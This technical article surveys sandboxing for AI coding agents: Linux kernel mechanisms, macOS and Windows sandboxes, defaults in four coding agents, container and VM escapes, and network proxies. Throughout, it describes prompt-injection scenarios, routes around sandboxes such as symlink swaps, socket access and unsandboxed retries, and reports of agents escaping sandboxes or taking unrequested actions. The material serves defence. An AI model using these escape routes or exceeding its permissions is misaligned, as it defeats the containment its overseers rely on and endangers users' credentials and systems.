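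Enforcers have bugs too. Rashidi reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor under rules that excluded modes without permission checks. Anthropic has also seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. The guarantee therefore holds only if the enforcer works. Enforcers still have an advantage over relying on the model, because engineers can find a specific fault and fix it for every wording of an attack. They can also choose parts that have survived years of attacks. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, and the failures were in components the company had built around it.

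A policy can also permit more than its author realises. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers he surveyed assumes that the policy contains no mistakes. Claude Code's standard sandbox policy, for example, allows commands to read files, restricts writing to the project folder and denies network access by default. Under this policy alone, Claude Code could follow the prompt from the phishing exercise and read the credentials file, but could not send the contents away. That protection then depends on every network address the user later approves, and an attacker has already used an approved address to take files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product.

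A strict sandbox policy can block useful work, which creates pressure to loosen it. Betts and colleagues found that many ordinary commands for building and testing software need permissions that a simple sandbox would deny. A policy for adding up one spreadsheet can be short enough for a person to check, but a general coding agent's policy has to allow far more. The most reliable safeguard is to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox, so that no mistake in its rules can expose them.

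A sandbox does not protect what is inside its boundary, even when its policy is correct and its enforcement is flawless. An agent that is allowed to edit a project can ruin it, even without an attacker. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they had been asked. Rashidi cites a measurement of such unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and reports finding no work on access control that addresses them.

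Narrower permissions and backups can reduce this kind of damage. Claude Cowork can give an agent a folder where it may read and write files but not delete them. Version control lets a developer restore overwritten code. Neither helps if the agent's output is wrong and another program acts on it before anyone notices. In the support system, a hostile script in the executor can't search for passwords, but it can write a false total into the results folder. The orchestrator may then request a refund for that amount. The sandbox doesn't block the false total, because its policy lets the script read the spreadsheet and write a total.

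## Restricting a process through the operating-system kernel

The Linux kernel offers several mechanisms for restricting a process, but no single command that turns a policy like the executor's into a sandbox. Each mechanism restricts something different, such as the files a process can open or the memory it can use, so the makers of coding agents combine them to cover the gaps each one leaves.

The executor in the support system works in a project folder, which holds the customer's spreadsheet and the scripts the model writes. In the example that follows, the executor can write only in that folder and has no network access.

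### What each Linux mechanism restricts and leaves open

The oldest restriction is the user ID. If the company runs the executor under a separate account, the kernel's ordinary permission check keeps it out of files that only an employee's account can read, such as the private SSH keys she uses to log in to other machines. A separate account doesn't restrict access to the network or to files that every account can read. On personal computers, developers usually want an agent to use their own files and tools, so the agent runs under their accounts and needs other limits.

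A process can also gain privileges by starting another program. Linux lets an administrator mark a program as set-user-ID, which makes it run with its owner's rights, often those of the administrator account, root. A process can give up this route by setting a flag called no_new_privs, which doesn't remove any privileges it already has. In *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to one of its newer mechanisms, Salaün (2026) warns that a sandboxed process without the flag could start a privileged program under restrictions that program doesn't expect, and so make it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges.

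Namespaces change which system resources are visible to a process. A process in its own mount namespace has a private arrangement of folders, and a process in its own network namespace has private network interfaces, with no outside connection unless somebody adds one. The sandbox fills the folder arrangement using bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear at a chosen place, read-only if required. If no mount includes the folder with the SSH keys, no path inside the sandbox leads to it. Several coding agents use Bubblewrap, a small program run as `bwrap`, to set up these namespaces and bind mounts.

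Programs on one machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which can appear as files. A process in its own network namespace can still connect to such a socket if it can see the file. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole host.

Namespaces also carry a security risk. An ordinary user must create a user namespace before creating any other kind, and a process inside a user namespace has all of root's special powers. These powers don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let ordinary users reach parts of the kernel that they otherwise couldn't. According to *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, attackers have used this feature, and Ubuntu has restricted it since version 23.10. Bubblewrap may need an extra security profile to run on those versions. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from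 creating user namespaces of their own, which breaks some container tools and the Chromium browser's own sandbox.

Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict itself without root or namespaces. The process lists the kinds of action to deny by default, adds rules that permit some of them in particular folders or on particular network ports, and applies the whole ruleset to itself. For the executor, the ruleset would amount to this:

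```text
deny by default:       read, run, write, create, delete, connect
allow in /:            read, run
allow in ~/project:    read, run, write, create, delete
```

Here `/` is the whole file system and `~` is the user's home folder. No rule permits a connection, so every connection fails. Landlock can only restrict a process further, because the kernel permits an action only if Landlock and all the kernel's other checks permit it. A process can add rulesets, up to 16 in total, but cannot remove any.

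Landlock restricts only the kinds of action listed in its ruleset, so any that the ruleset's author forgets remain unrestricted. Its network rules apply to port numbers, not addresses, so a process allowed to connect to port 443 can reach practically every website. Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, including changes to a file's permissions. With Landlock alone, the executor could therefore make the employee's SSH key readable to every account on the machine. A read-only mount would prevent this.

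The available rules also depend on the kernel's version. Landlock gained rules for TCP in the fourth version of its interface and for UDP in the tenth. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever rules the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. This is reasonable for an application that uses Landlock for some protection against its own bugs. It is riskier for an executor that runs strangers' code, because on an old kernel the executor would keep running without its network rules.

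Seccomp filters system calls. The process gives the kernel a small program that examines the system call number and arguments of every later call and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or hand it to a supervisor. This works well for calls the executor never needs, such as those that load code into the kernel, and it reduces the number of kernel bugs an attacker can reach. But a seccomp filter can't distinguish the SSH key from the spreadsheet, because a program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the filter receives the address rather than the name.

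Betts and colleagues ran into this limit when they built Cursor's sandbox, which was meant to hide any file the user had listed as off limits. On macOS, the system could check each file when a command tried to open it. On Linux, they had to find all the listed files in advance and cover each with a locked copy, which became the slowest part of the sandbox.

The kernel uses control groups, or cgroups, to cap the total memory and processor time that a group of processes can use, so a script that never stops can't starve the orchestrator on the same machine. Cgroups don't restrict which files those processes can read.

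### Building the executor's sandbox

The steps have to come in a suitable order, because some of the mechanisms block the system calls needed to set up others. A sandbox that used all of them could start the model's script like this:

1. The harness creates a child process, which begins as a copy of the harness, and places it in a cgroup with limits on memory and processor time.
2. The child enters new user, mount and network namespaces, which cuts it off from the network.
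3. It mounts the whole file system read-only, mounts the project folder again as writable, and makes any protected folders inside the project read-only once more.
4. It closes the files and connections it inherited from the harness and doesn't need.
5. It sets no_new_privs and applies the Landlock ruleset.
6. It installs the seccomp filter.
7. It calls `execve`, the system call that replaces the program in a process with another one, and the script starts.

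OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* gives the same order of mounts for bubblewrap. A later mount covers an earlier one, so mounting the whole file system read-only last would make the project folder read-only too. The mounts come before Landlock because a process under Landlock's file restrictions can no longer change its mounts. Inherited files need closing because Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before the rules applied. The seccomp filter comes last because it may block calls that the earlier steps need.

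All the limits are in place before `execve` runs the script, so none of its code runs without them. They also apply to any programs the script starts, and to any that those programs start, because Linux creates each new process as a copy of its parent, with the same namespaces, cgroup, no_new_privs flag, Landlock rules and seccomp filters. `execve` changes the program but keeps these restrictions, and no system call lets a process remove the flag, the rules or the filters.

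A new process doesn't inherit the sandbox's restrictions if a program outside the sandbox starts it. If the executor can send a request to Docker's socket, Docker starts the resulting program, which has none of the executor's limits. For the same reason, Zed blocks access to the system services that launch applications on macOS. Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time and share its memory, can also lack the restrictions. By default, Landlock restricts the thread that applies it and that thread's later children, but not other threads that are already running. Recent kernels can restrict all of a program's threads at once.

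### Five operations under two policies

Suppose the attacker's text leads the model to write a script that tries five operations. One policy lets the script read from any folder, while a stricter one limits it to the project folder and the system folders that hold Python and its libraries.

| Operation | Reading allowed everywhere | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet in the project folder | Succeeds | Succeeds |
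| Write a total in the project folder | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read an SSH key in the home folder | Succeeds | Fails |
| Write to the shell start-up file, `~/.bashrc` | Fails | Fails |
| Open a connection to an outside server | Fails | Fails |

The start-up file matters because the user's shell runs its commands with her full access and no sandbox whenever she opens a terminal. With the mounts described above, the attempt to change the file fails with the error "Read-only file system", and the connection typically fails with "Network is unreachable".

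The policies differ only in whether the script can read the SSH key. If it can, only the network limit protects the key. That limit doesn't cover the harness, which adds whatever the script prints to the conversation, so a later call to a tool with network access could send the key out. The stricter policy prevents this by stopping the script from reading the key, but somebody has to work out which system folders every tool needs.

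Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives these settings for a narrower policy in Claude Code, where `.` stands for the project folder:

```json
{"sandbox": {"enabled": true,
  "filesystem": {"denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."]}}}
```

This Claude Code setting blocks the home folder but leaves the rest of the disk readable, which may not be enough on a server that keeps customer records elsewhere. It also has no effect on Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a stricter profile for Codex that blocks reading across the whole file system, then allows it for the project and a minimal set of system folders.

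### Arguments that change after the check

Some policies depend on values that appear only when a command runs. Suppose the executor needs exchange rates to add up charges in several currencies, and the company allows connections only to one server that supplies them. Landlock can't enforce this because its network rules cover only ports. A seccomp filter can't either, because the destination is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. But the filter can pause the call and refer it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that reads the destination from memory and decides whether to allow the connection.

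A simple supervisor would read the address, find it on the allowlist and tell the kernel to continue. The kernel would then read the address from the program's memory again to make the connection. Between the two readings, another thread of the same program could replace the approved address. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap is short, but hostile code can keep trying until it succeeds.

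*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents' commands that avoids the second reading of the address. Its supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself, using that copy and a duplicate of the program's socket. It never lets the original call continue, so later changes to the program's memory don't affect the connection. The supervisor also checks that the process that made the call still exists, in case another has taken its place.

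Sandlock sends the supervisor only decisions that can't be made before the command starts. Restrictions known in advance, such as which folders the command may read and which system calls it may not make, go into Landlock rules or a seccomp filter for the kernel to enforce. File permissions stay with Landlock so that the supervisor doesn't have to check a path that the program could still change. The command can't start until the supervisor is ready. Sandlock also refuses to run on kernels whose version of Landlock lacks the rules it needs, whereas Salaün's example program would run with fewer.

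Starting a program is harder to handle, because the supervisor can't call `execve` on another process's behalf. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could change the relevant memory, reads the arguments and only then lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call. Wang and Zheng use a program's name to detect when a job moves to a new phase, but not as a security boundary, since an attacker can rename a program or write a substitute. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages, and the harness can withdraw access when the tests begin.

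Sandlock works without root, namespaces or cgroups, which weakens its resource limits. The supervisor adds up the memory a process requests and ends the process if the total is too high, but it misses some kinds of memory growth. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for buggy code but recommend cgroups against hostile code, which the executor may be running.

In tests on one workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added a median of about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command over 20 runs. That delay hardly matters even if an agent runs hundreds of commands. The Redis database handled about 75,200 writes a second in the sandbox, compared with 75,500 without it. Messages that passed through the supervisor slowed down more. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is still negligible compared with the time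 a call to a language model takes.

Sandlock also gave the right result in all ten of the authors' security checks, which covered files, connections, separate stages of a job and resource limits. The checks involved ordinary attempts to do something allowed or forbidden. None attempted to exploit the race condition that the supervisor is designed to prevent, so the argument for that defence relies on its design.

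### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location, so a path can lead somewhere new even if its text stays the same. If `~/project/data` links to the folder with the SSH keys, a check that only compares text will treat it as inside the project. Software must therefore resolve every link before comparing a path with the policy, and then use the same file or folder that it checked.

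Zed describes how a bubblewrap sandbox could fail when a user approves extra access. An agent that can already write in one folder requests write access to a folder inside it, and the user agrees. If the agent replaces the inner folder with a link to the user's home folder before bubblewrap mounts it, the sandbox would make the home folder writable. The agent usually has a few hundred microseconds to make the swap. Zed detects the change and refuses to run the command.

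The fix is to open the folder first and keep the resulting file descriptor, a handle that identifies the folder itself rather than its name. Zed checks the path and keeps the handle so that the approval stays tied to the same folder. Landlock's rules also identify folders by such handles. The method is less certain on Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows, because a Linux handle to a file on the Windows drive may not keep pointing to the same file. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this in their tests, but they don't guarantee that nobody can.

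Files that don't exist yet cause a related problem, because a mount can only cover a path that exists. Zed normally protects `.git` folders, but it warns that the agent can create one inside a folder that had none when the sandbox started. Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder wherever a protected file is missing and removes it after the command. Occasionally a placeholder stays behind and prevents the user from creating the real file.

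### macOS and Windows

On macOS, all four of the coding agents compared below use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The harness writes a list of rules, called a profile, that covers files, the network and other services. It then uses `sandbox-exec` to run the command under that profile. The rules apply to the command and every process it starts. They can match file paths by pattern, so a single rule can protect every `.git/hooks` folder in a project, including those that don't exist yet.

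Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Betts and colleagues note that Chrome and other important applications still use it. They rejected Apple's newer App Sandbox because Cursor would have had to sign every program an agent might run, including ones the agent had written or modified, which would then inherit users' trust in Cursor.

Windows has no close equivalent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI built its own sandbox. AppContainer, Windows' native sandbox, suits applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may need almost any tool. Windows Sandbox opens a separate, disposable desktop, away from the user's real files, and isn't available on Home editions. Windows can also assign trust levels to processes, but marking the project as writable by low-trust processes would open it to all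 of them, not only the agent's.

OpenAI's first version used a write-restricted token, a form of identity for which Windows checks every write twice. Both the user and a special identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox must have permission to write to the file. This confined writing well. To block network access, the version set environment variables, which many programs read when they connect, to point to a dead address. This did not enforce the block, because any program that ignored the variables could still connect.

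The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts. A firewall rule blocks outgoing traffic from every program running under one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights. OpenAI had hoped to avoid that, but Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to a restricted token alone. Cursor, Claude Code and Zed instead run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL. Outside WSL, Claude Code and Zed run commands on Windows without a sandbox.

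### The defaults in four coding agents

The companies' own documentation gives the following defaults for commands on the user's machine:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | Yes, since version 1.14 |
| Reading | Almost everywhere | Almost everywhere | Outside the project too | Most of the file system |
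| Writing | Project and temporary files | Project and temporary files | Project and temporary files | Project and temporary files |
| Network | Closed until approved | Off | Open to a built-in list of sites | Closed until approved |
| Main Linux mechanism | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp | Bubblewrap |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | Refuses policies it cannot enforce | A classifier reviews commands outside it | May run the command without it, with a warning |

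All four sandboxes would normally stop the executor from changing the shell start-up file, but would let it read an SSH key. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to list their own. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes an optional setting, added in October 2026, that limits reading to the project, the system files that tools need and any folders the user adds.

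Cursor has the most permissive default for network access. Its built-in list of allowed sites is mainly for software downloads, but it includes github.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad site can let stolen data out. Cursor also lets scripts read files by default, so a hostile script might be able to read a key and send it out without any approval. Users can replace the built-in list with their own.

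All four also protect some files inside the project, because other programs later run them or follow the instructions in them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps three folders read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.agents` and `.codex`, where they exist.

The products differ most when the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing or Ubuntu's restriction blocks it. Claude Code then runs commands without it under its usual permission rules, so the user again depends on approval prompts or a classifier. Zed may run the command anyway and put a warning in the tool's output. In Cursor's recommended mode, a classifier reviews calls that don't use the sandbox, presumably including those made when the sandbox can't start.

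Codex is stricter. On macOS it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux and Windows it refuses policies its sandbox doesn't support. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, if bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex tries a bundled substitute and warns the user at start-up if the substitute can't create the namespace it needs.

If a badly configured machine can't start the sandbox, an agent that runs without it is still useful, and a developer at the keyboard may notice the warning. The executor in a support system runs unattended, so it should stop instead. In Claude Code, an administrator can use the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make the program exit at start-up if the sandbox isn't available.

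A second setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, controls what happens when the sandbox works but blocks a particular command. By default, Claude Code may then retry the command outside the sandbox. The retry normally requires approval, but if the user has already written a rule allowing that command, such as one for the download tool `curl`, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

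## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Every Linux mechanism in the executor's sandbox depends on the kernel of the host, the machine the code runs on. A script that can exploit a flaw in that kernel may be able to escape all of its restrictions at once. Other kinds of sandbox reduce this risk by sharing less with the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies agent sandboxes partly by whether they share the host's kernel. Process restrictions and containers do, while virtual machines run their own kernels.

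### Containers

A container is a group of processes that the kernel confines with namespaces, cgroups and usually a seccomp filter. Its image is a packaged file system that holds the programs those processes need. To the executor's script, a container looks like a separate computer with Python installed, but the script's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Docker and similar tools set up containers through a program called a runtime, usually runc, which often has root privileges on the host. A single flaw in either the kernel or the runtime can break the isolation.

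In January 2024 runc's maintainers fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-21626. LWN explains that runc left open a file descriptor for a host folder while starting a container. A mount namespace hides paths, but a process that already holds a descriptor doesn't need a path, so a hostile container could use the leaked descriptor to reach the host's files. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, warned that the leak could be exploited in several ways, all of which allowed a full escape.

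Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three more flaws that November, all involving `/proc`, a folder where the kernel presents information and settings as files. Some of those settings control the whole machine, so runc blocks access to them inside the container. In two of the flaws, runc didn't properly check that it was mounting the file it expected, so an attacker could substitute a symbolic link and make runc expose a machine-wide setting. The third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes, including those that switch on AppArmor and SELinux, two further access-control systems in the kernel. Those systems therefore couldn't be a dependable second defence.

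The fix took more than 20 patches. Sarai also recommends running containers without root privileges on the host, because the kernel then blocks most of the dangerous writes. Two other runtimes, youki and crun, had similar flaws.

All three attacks depend on control over how the container's folders are mounted. An attacker might get that control when a coding agent builds a stranger's project, because a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image, can specify mounts. An executor that always starts the same trusted image with the same mounts doesn't give an attacker that control. The consequences are worst on shared servers. CNCF (2025), the foundation behind Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, warns that one escape could give an attacker access to every other container on the same server and possibly the whole cluster.

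Exploiting Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel flaw that became public in spring 2026, didn't require any control over the set-up. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in a page cache shared by all containers on a host. Copy Fail let an ordinary process alter those copies, including copies of programs that run as root. The files on disk stay unchanged, so software that checks them for tampering finds nothing. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* lists every kernel since version 4.14 as affected if certain cryptographic features are available.

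Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for agents, found that code in its sandboxes could trigger the flaw until the company applied a fix. On shared servers, one customer's code could have altered cached files that another customer's sandbox used, although Daytona saw no escape to the host. E2B, which gives each sandbox its own virtual machine, reports that the flaw did not affect it. E2B has a commercial interest in this claim, but Bugcrowd, a security company, also lists gVisor and Firecracker, the technology underlying E2B, as unaffected.

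### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program. When the executor's script opens the spreadsheet, the request takes this route:

1. gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry handles the call with its own code, as a kernel would.
3. If it needs something it cannot reach, such as a file on the host, it asks a helper process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges.
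4. The Sentry returns the result to the script.

The script can still make a wide range of system calls, but according to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry carries them out itself instead of forwarding them to the host. The Sentry needs only a small set of the host's system calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest.

An attacker who took over the Sentry would still be inside a restricted Linux process. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls this a two-layer sandbox, and an escape usually requires a flaw in each layer. A single flaw could be enough if it were in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses and the script could trigger it through the Sentry.

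The Sentry has to imitate Linux, and it does so imperfectly. Wang and Zheng give the example of build tools, which may run slowly or fail because they can depend on subtle details of system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that an attacker may not need to escape a sandbox that can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, the guest kernel, on virtual hardware. The script's system calls go to the guest kernel, which uses the host mainly for virtual devices such as a disk or network card. On a Linux host, KVM, a part of the host's kernel, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate, and an ordinary program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the devices. To break out into the host, even an attacker with root access in the guest has to find a flaw in KVM, the monitor or another host service that the guest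 can contact.

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor for microVMs, small virtual machines that have few devices and start quickly. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a companion program, the jailer, that confines each Firecracker process with ordinary Linux restrictions in case an attacker breaks out of the microVM. The jailer had a flaw involving symbolic links that could let someone overwrite files on the host.

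A flaw in Firecracker therefore doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the host. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a memory error, reported by Anthropic, in the code for one type of virtual device. An attacker with root access in the guest could exploit it to crash Firecracker and, under further conditions, might have been able to run code on the host. The feature is off by default, and the error didn't affect any AWS services.

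A flaw in KVM is more serious because KVM is part of the host's kernel. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) describes one that became public in July. Published code lets a guest crash its host, and according to some reports a full takeover is possible. The flaw affects Intel and AMD machines that allow nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Updating the guest doesn't help, but administrators can turn nested virtualization off until they have installed a repaired kernel on the host.

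Kata Containers runs ordinary container images inside lightweight virtual machines, so companies can keep their container tools. Two flaws disclosed in summer 2026 were in the service that shares the host's folders with the guest. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) explains that in one configuration this service ran as root on the host with its own sandboxing turned off, so root in the guest could become root on the host. GCVE (2026) records a second flaw: the default settings let anyone who could create a container pass options to the same service and expose the host's files. Version 3.31.0 fixed both. Most agents need access to their users' files, so a folder-sharing service deserves as much scrutiny as the virtual hardware.

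### What stronger isolation costs

Wang and Zheng compared their own sandbox, Sandlock, with Docker on a workstation. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a competing system for cloud servers, includes separate measurements of gVisor and Firecracker. Khan timed Docker on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026). *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports gVisor's overhead in a deployment of healthcare agents.

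| Option | Start-up | Running cost | Measured by, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 0.12 ms per web request | *Nanvix*, 20-core Xeon server |
| Docker | About 260 ms | About 24% lower database throughput | Wang and Zheng, six-core workstation |
| Docker | 1,157 ms | – | Khan, Azure server with a hard disk |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms per web request | *Nanvix*, same server |
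| gVisor | – | File reads 20–40% slower | *Caging the Agents*, Kubernetes |
| Firecracker, full start | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms per web request | *Nanvix*, same server |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | – | *Nanvix*, same server |

Loading a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a virtual machine that is already running, removes most of Firecracker's startup delay. Storage also affects startup time, and Khan's containers started about twice as fast on a solid-state disk.

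Start-up times from different sources aren't directly comparable. Wang and Zheng timed a command that prints a line of text, whereas the *Nanvix* figures also include setting up a network and answering a web request. That may explain why Wang and Zheng list Firecracker at about 100 ms, a tenth of the *Nanvix* figure for a full start. They also didn't benchmark Firecracker themselves.

For most agents, these delays are small compared with a call to a language model, which *Caging the Agents* puts at 500 to 3,000 ms. A coding agent would keep its user waiting if it started a new virtual machine for each of several hundred commands, but it can use one machine for the whole session. The delays matter more to cloud providers. In a deliberately harsh test in *Nanvix*, where every request started a new sandbox, one server sustained about 43 requests a second with Firecracker and 4,310 with ordinary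 processes.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Google's service for agents uses gVisor, Microsoft's uses virtual machines and Cloudflare's uses containers. In June 2026, AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, a Firecracker-based service specifically for running code written by users or AI (AWS, 2026).

Companies that run their own servers can use Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project. Kubernetes (2026) explains that its standard tools don't suit an agent's workspace, which is a single container that has to keep its identity and files over time. The project manages such workspaces but, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, leaves isolation to a runtime such as gVisor or Kata, so the protection depends on which runtime the company selects. Pools of sandboxes started in advance can hide the start-up delay. Google Cloud reports that its version supplies 90% of sandboxes within 200 ms. Narasimha (2026), in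 *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or hostile instructions from one user to the next.

### Two designs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses gVisor for one of its products and a virtual machine for another. When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The isolation mainly serves to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and to protect customers from one another.

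Claude Cowork does office work on the user's computer, so it needs access to real files. Anthropic expected that few Cowork users could judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted a fixed boundary instead of approval prompts. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The only host folders visible inside it were the workspace the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the machine received a limited token for each session.

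The harness's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the machine had the authority to exempt a command from the limits. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms were enforced outside the guest's kernel, so they would have held even against an attacker with root access in the guest.

This design made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't run or help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside, broke when the machine was updated and sometimes needed programs on the host, such as databases.

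Anthropic judges that moving the agent's loop out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, since the machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That argument is convincing for scripts the model writes, but the machine no longer confines the effects of a flaw in the loop, and it gives no protection from a malicious local tool server. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets a company's administrators decide which to allow.

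The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as one process. If a script inside the virtual machine started searching the workspace for passwords, the EDR software couldn't detect it. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but only after the fact, and Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A process-level sandbox such as Claude Code's runs commands as ordinary processes on the host, where monitoring software can normally detect them.

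### Whether an agent needs its own kernel

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for developers' own machines and did not aim to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. This choice is defensible because a developer's computer usually has one user, and someone who plants instructions in a README file has easier ways to steal a password than attacking the kernel. If code in the sandbox can read the password and contact the attacker's server, a separate kernel does not prevent the theft.

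Convenience also matters, because a light sandbox that starts in milliseconds can protect people who would never install a virtual machine. In an informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% ran them in any sandbox, and difficult set-up was one of the obstacles. Prasakis nevertheless built a virtual machine for macOS, and argues that its small guest kernel keeps the host's kernel out of the agent's reach. Whether the virtual machine is safer than Apple's Seatbelt depends on the attacks a user expects, and Prasakis leaves that question open.

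Public exploits make kernel flaws harder to ignore. Bugcrowd describes an easy-to-use exploit for Copy Fail that works on almost every Linux distribution since 2017, so an attacker only has to get an agent to run it on a machine without the fix. An agent may also find a way out by itself. Rashidi reports that capable models can find and exploit known kinds of weakness in containers. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after escaping its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities. That system defeated network controls, so the incident shows what such systems can do but is weaker evidence that a separate kernel would have stopped it.

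The argument for separate kernels is much stronger on servers that run code for many customers, where Wang and Zheng themselves recommend microVMs for hostile code. Copy Fail showed how one customer's code could affect another's through a shared kernel. Virtual machines have had serious flaws too, so the choice between products also depends on how quickly their makers fix them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on six measures, including past vulnerabilities and repair speed, and concluded that no single measure was enough to rank them.

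The support system's executor is closer to the shared server than to the developer's laptop, because any customer can send it a spreadsheet and it runs on the orchestrator's machine, which may hold other customers' records. Using a new gVisor container or microVM for each ticket, with only that ticket's spreadsheet inside, would keep a hostile script away from the host's kernel and from other tickets. Going by the *Nanvix* measurements, starting a microVM from a snapshot would add roughly 70 to 160 ms per ticket, which is less time than one call to the model takes.

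## Controlling network traffic and credentials

Even in its own microVM, the executor's script can send whatever it reads to any server it can contact. The sandbox has to limit both file access and network traffic, because an attacker can get around either limit if the other is missing.

A script restricted only by file limits can send out everything it is allowed to read, which in many coding agents includes SSH keys. If only the network is limited, the script can still change a file that another program will later use with full network access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of a script that rewrites the settings files for Git or the download tool curl, which can redirect sensitive data to an attacker the next time the user runs that tool. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers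 network limits and a ban on writing outside the project mandatory, but only recommends limits on reading. These priorities rely heavily on the network limit, since a script that can read a key needs only one permitted connection to send it out.

### A proxy outside the sandbox

The safest network policy is no network at all. The executor could manage with that even if it needed exchange rates, because the harness could download them first and put them in the project folder. A coding agent usually has to reach some sites itself, for example to install packages. For this, developers use a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. Anthropic describes the one in Claude Code, which runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, a script's request to `rates.example` takes these steps:

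1. The script runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. Its only way out is a relay to the proxy.
2. Environment variables direct the script's software to the proxy, so it asks the proxy for a connection to `rates.example`.
3. The proxy compares that hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If neither list covers it, the user or a classifier usually decides.
4. The proxy looks up the server's address. It refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the one where a cloud machine can obtain its own credentials.
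5. The proxy connects to the server and passes data in both directions.

A program that ignores the environment variables has no other route to the network, unlike in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, so its connection fails. Most database clients also ignore the variables, so they can't reach even an allowed host. Users can exempt these clients from the sandbox, but this also removes the limits on their file access.

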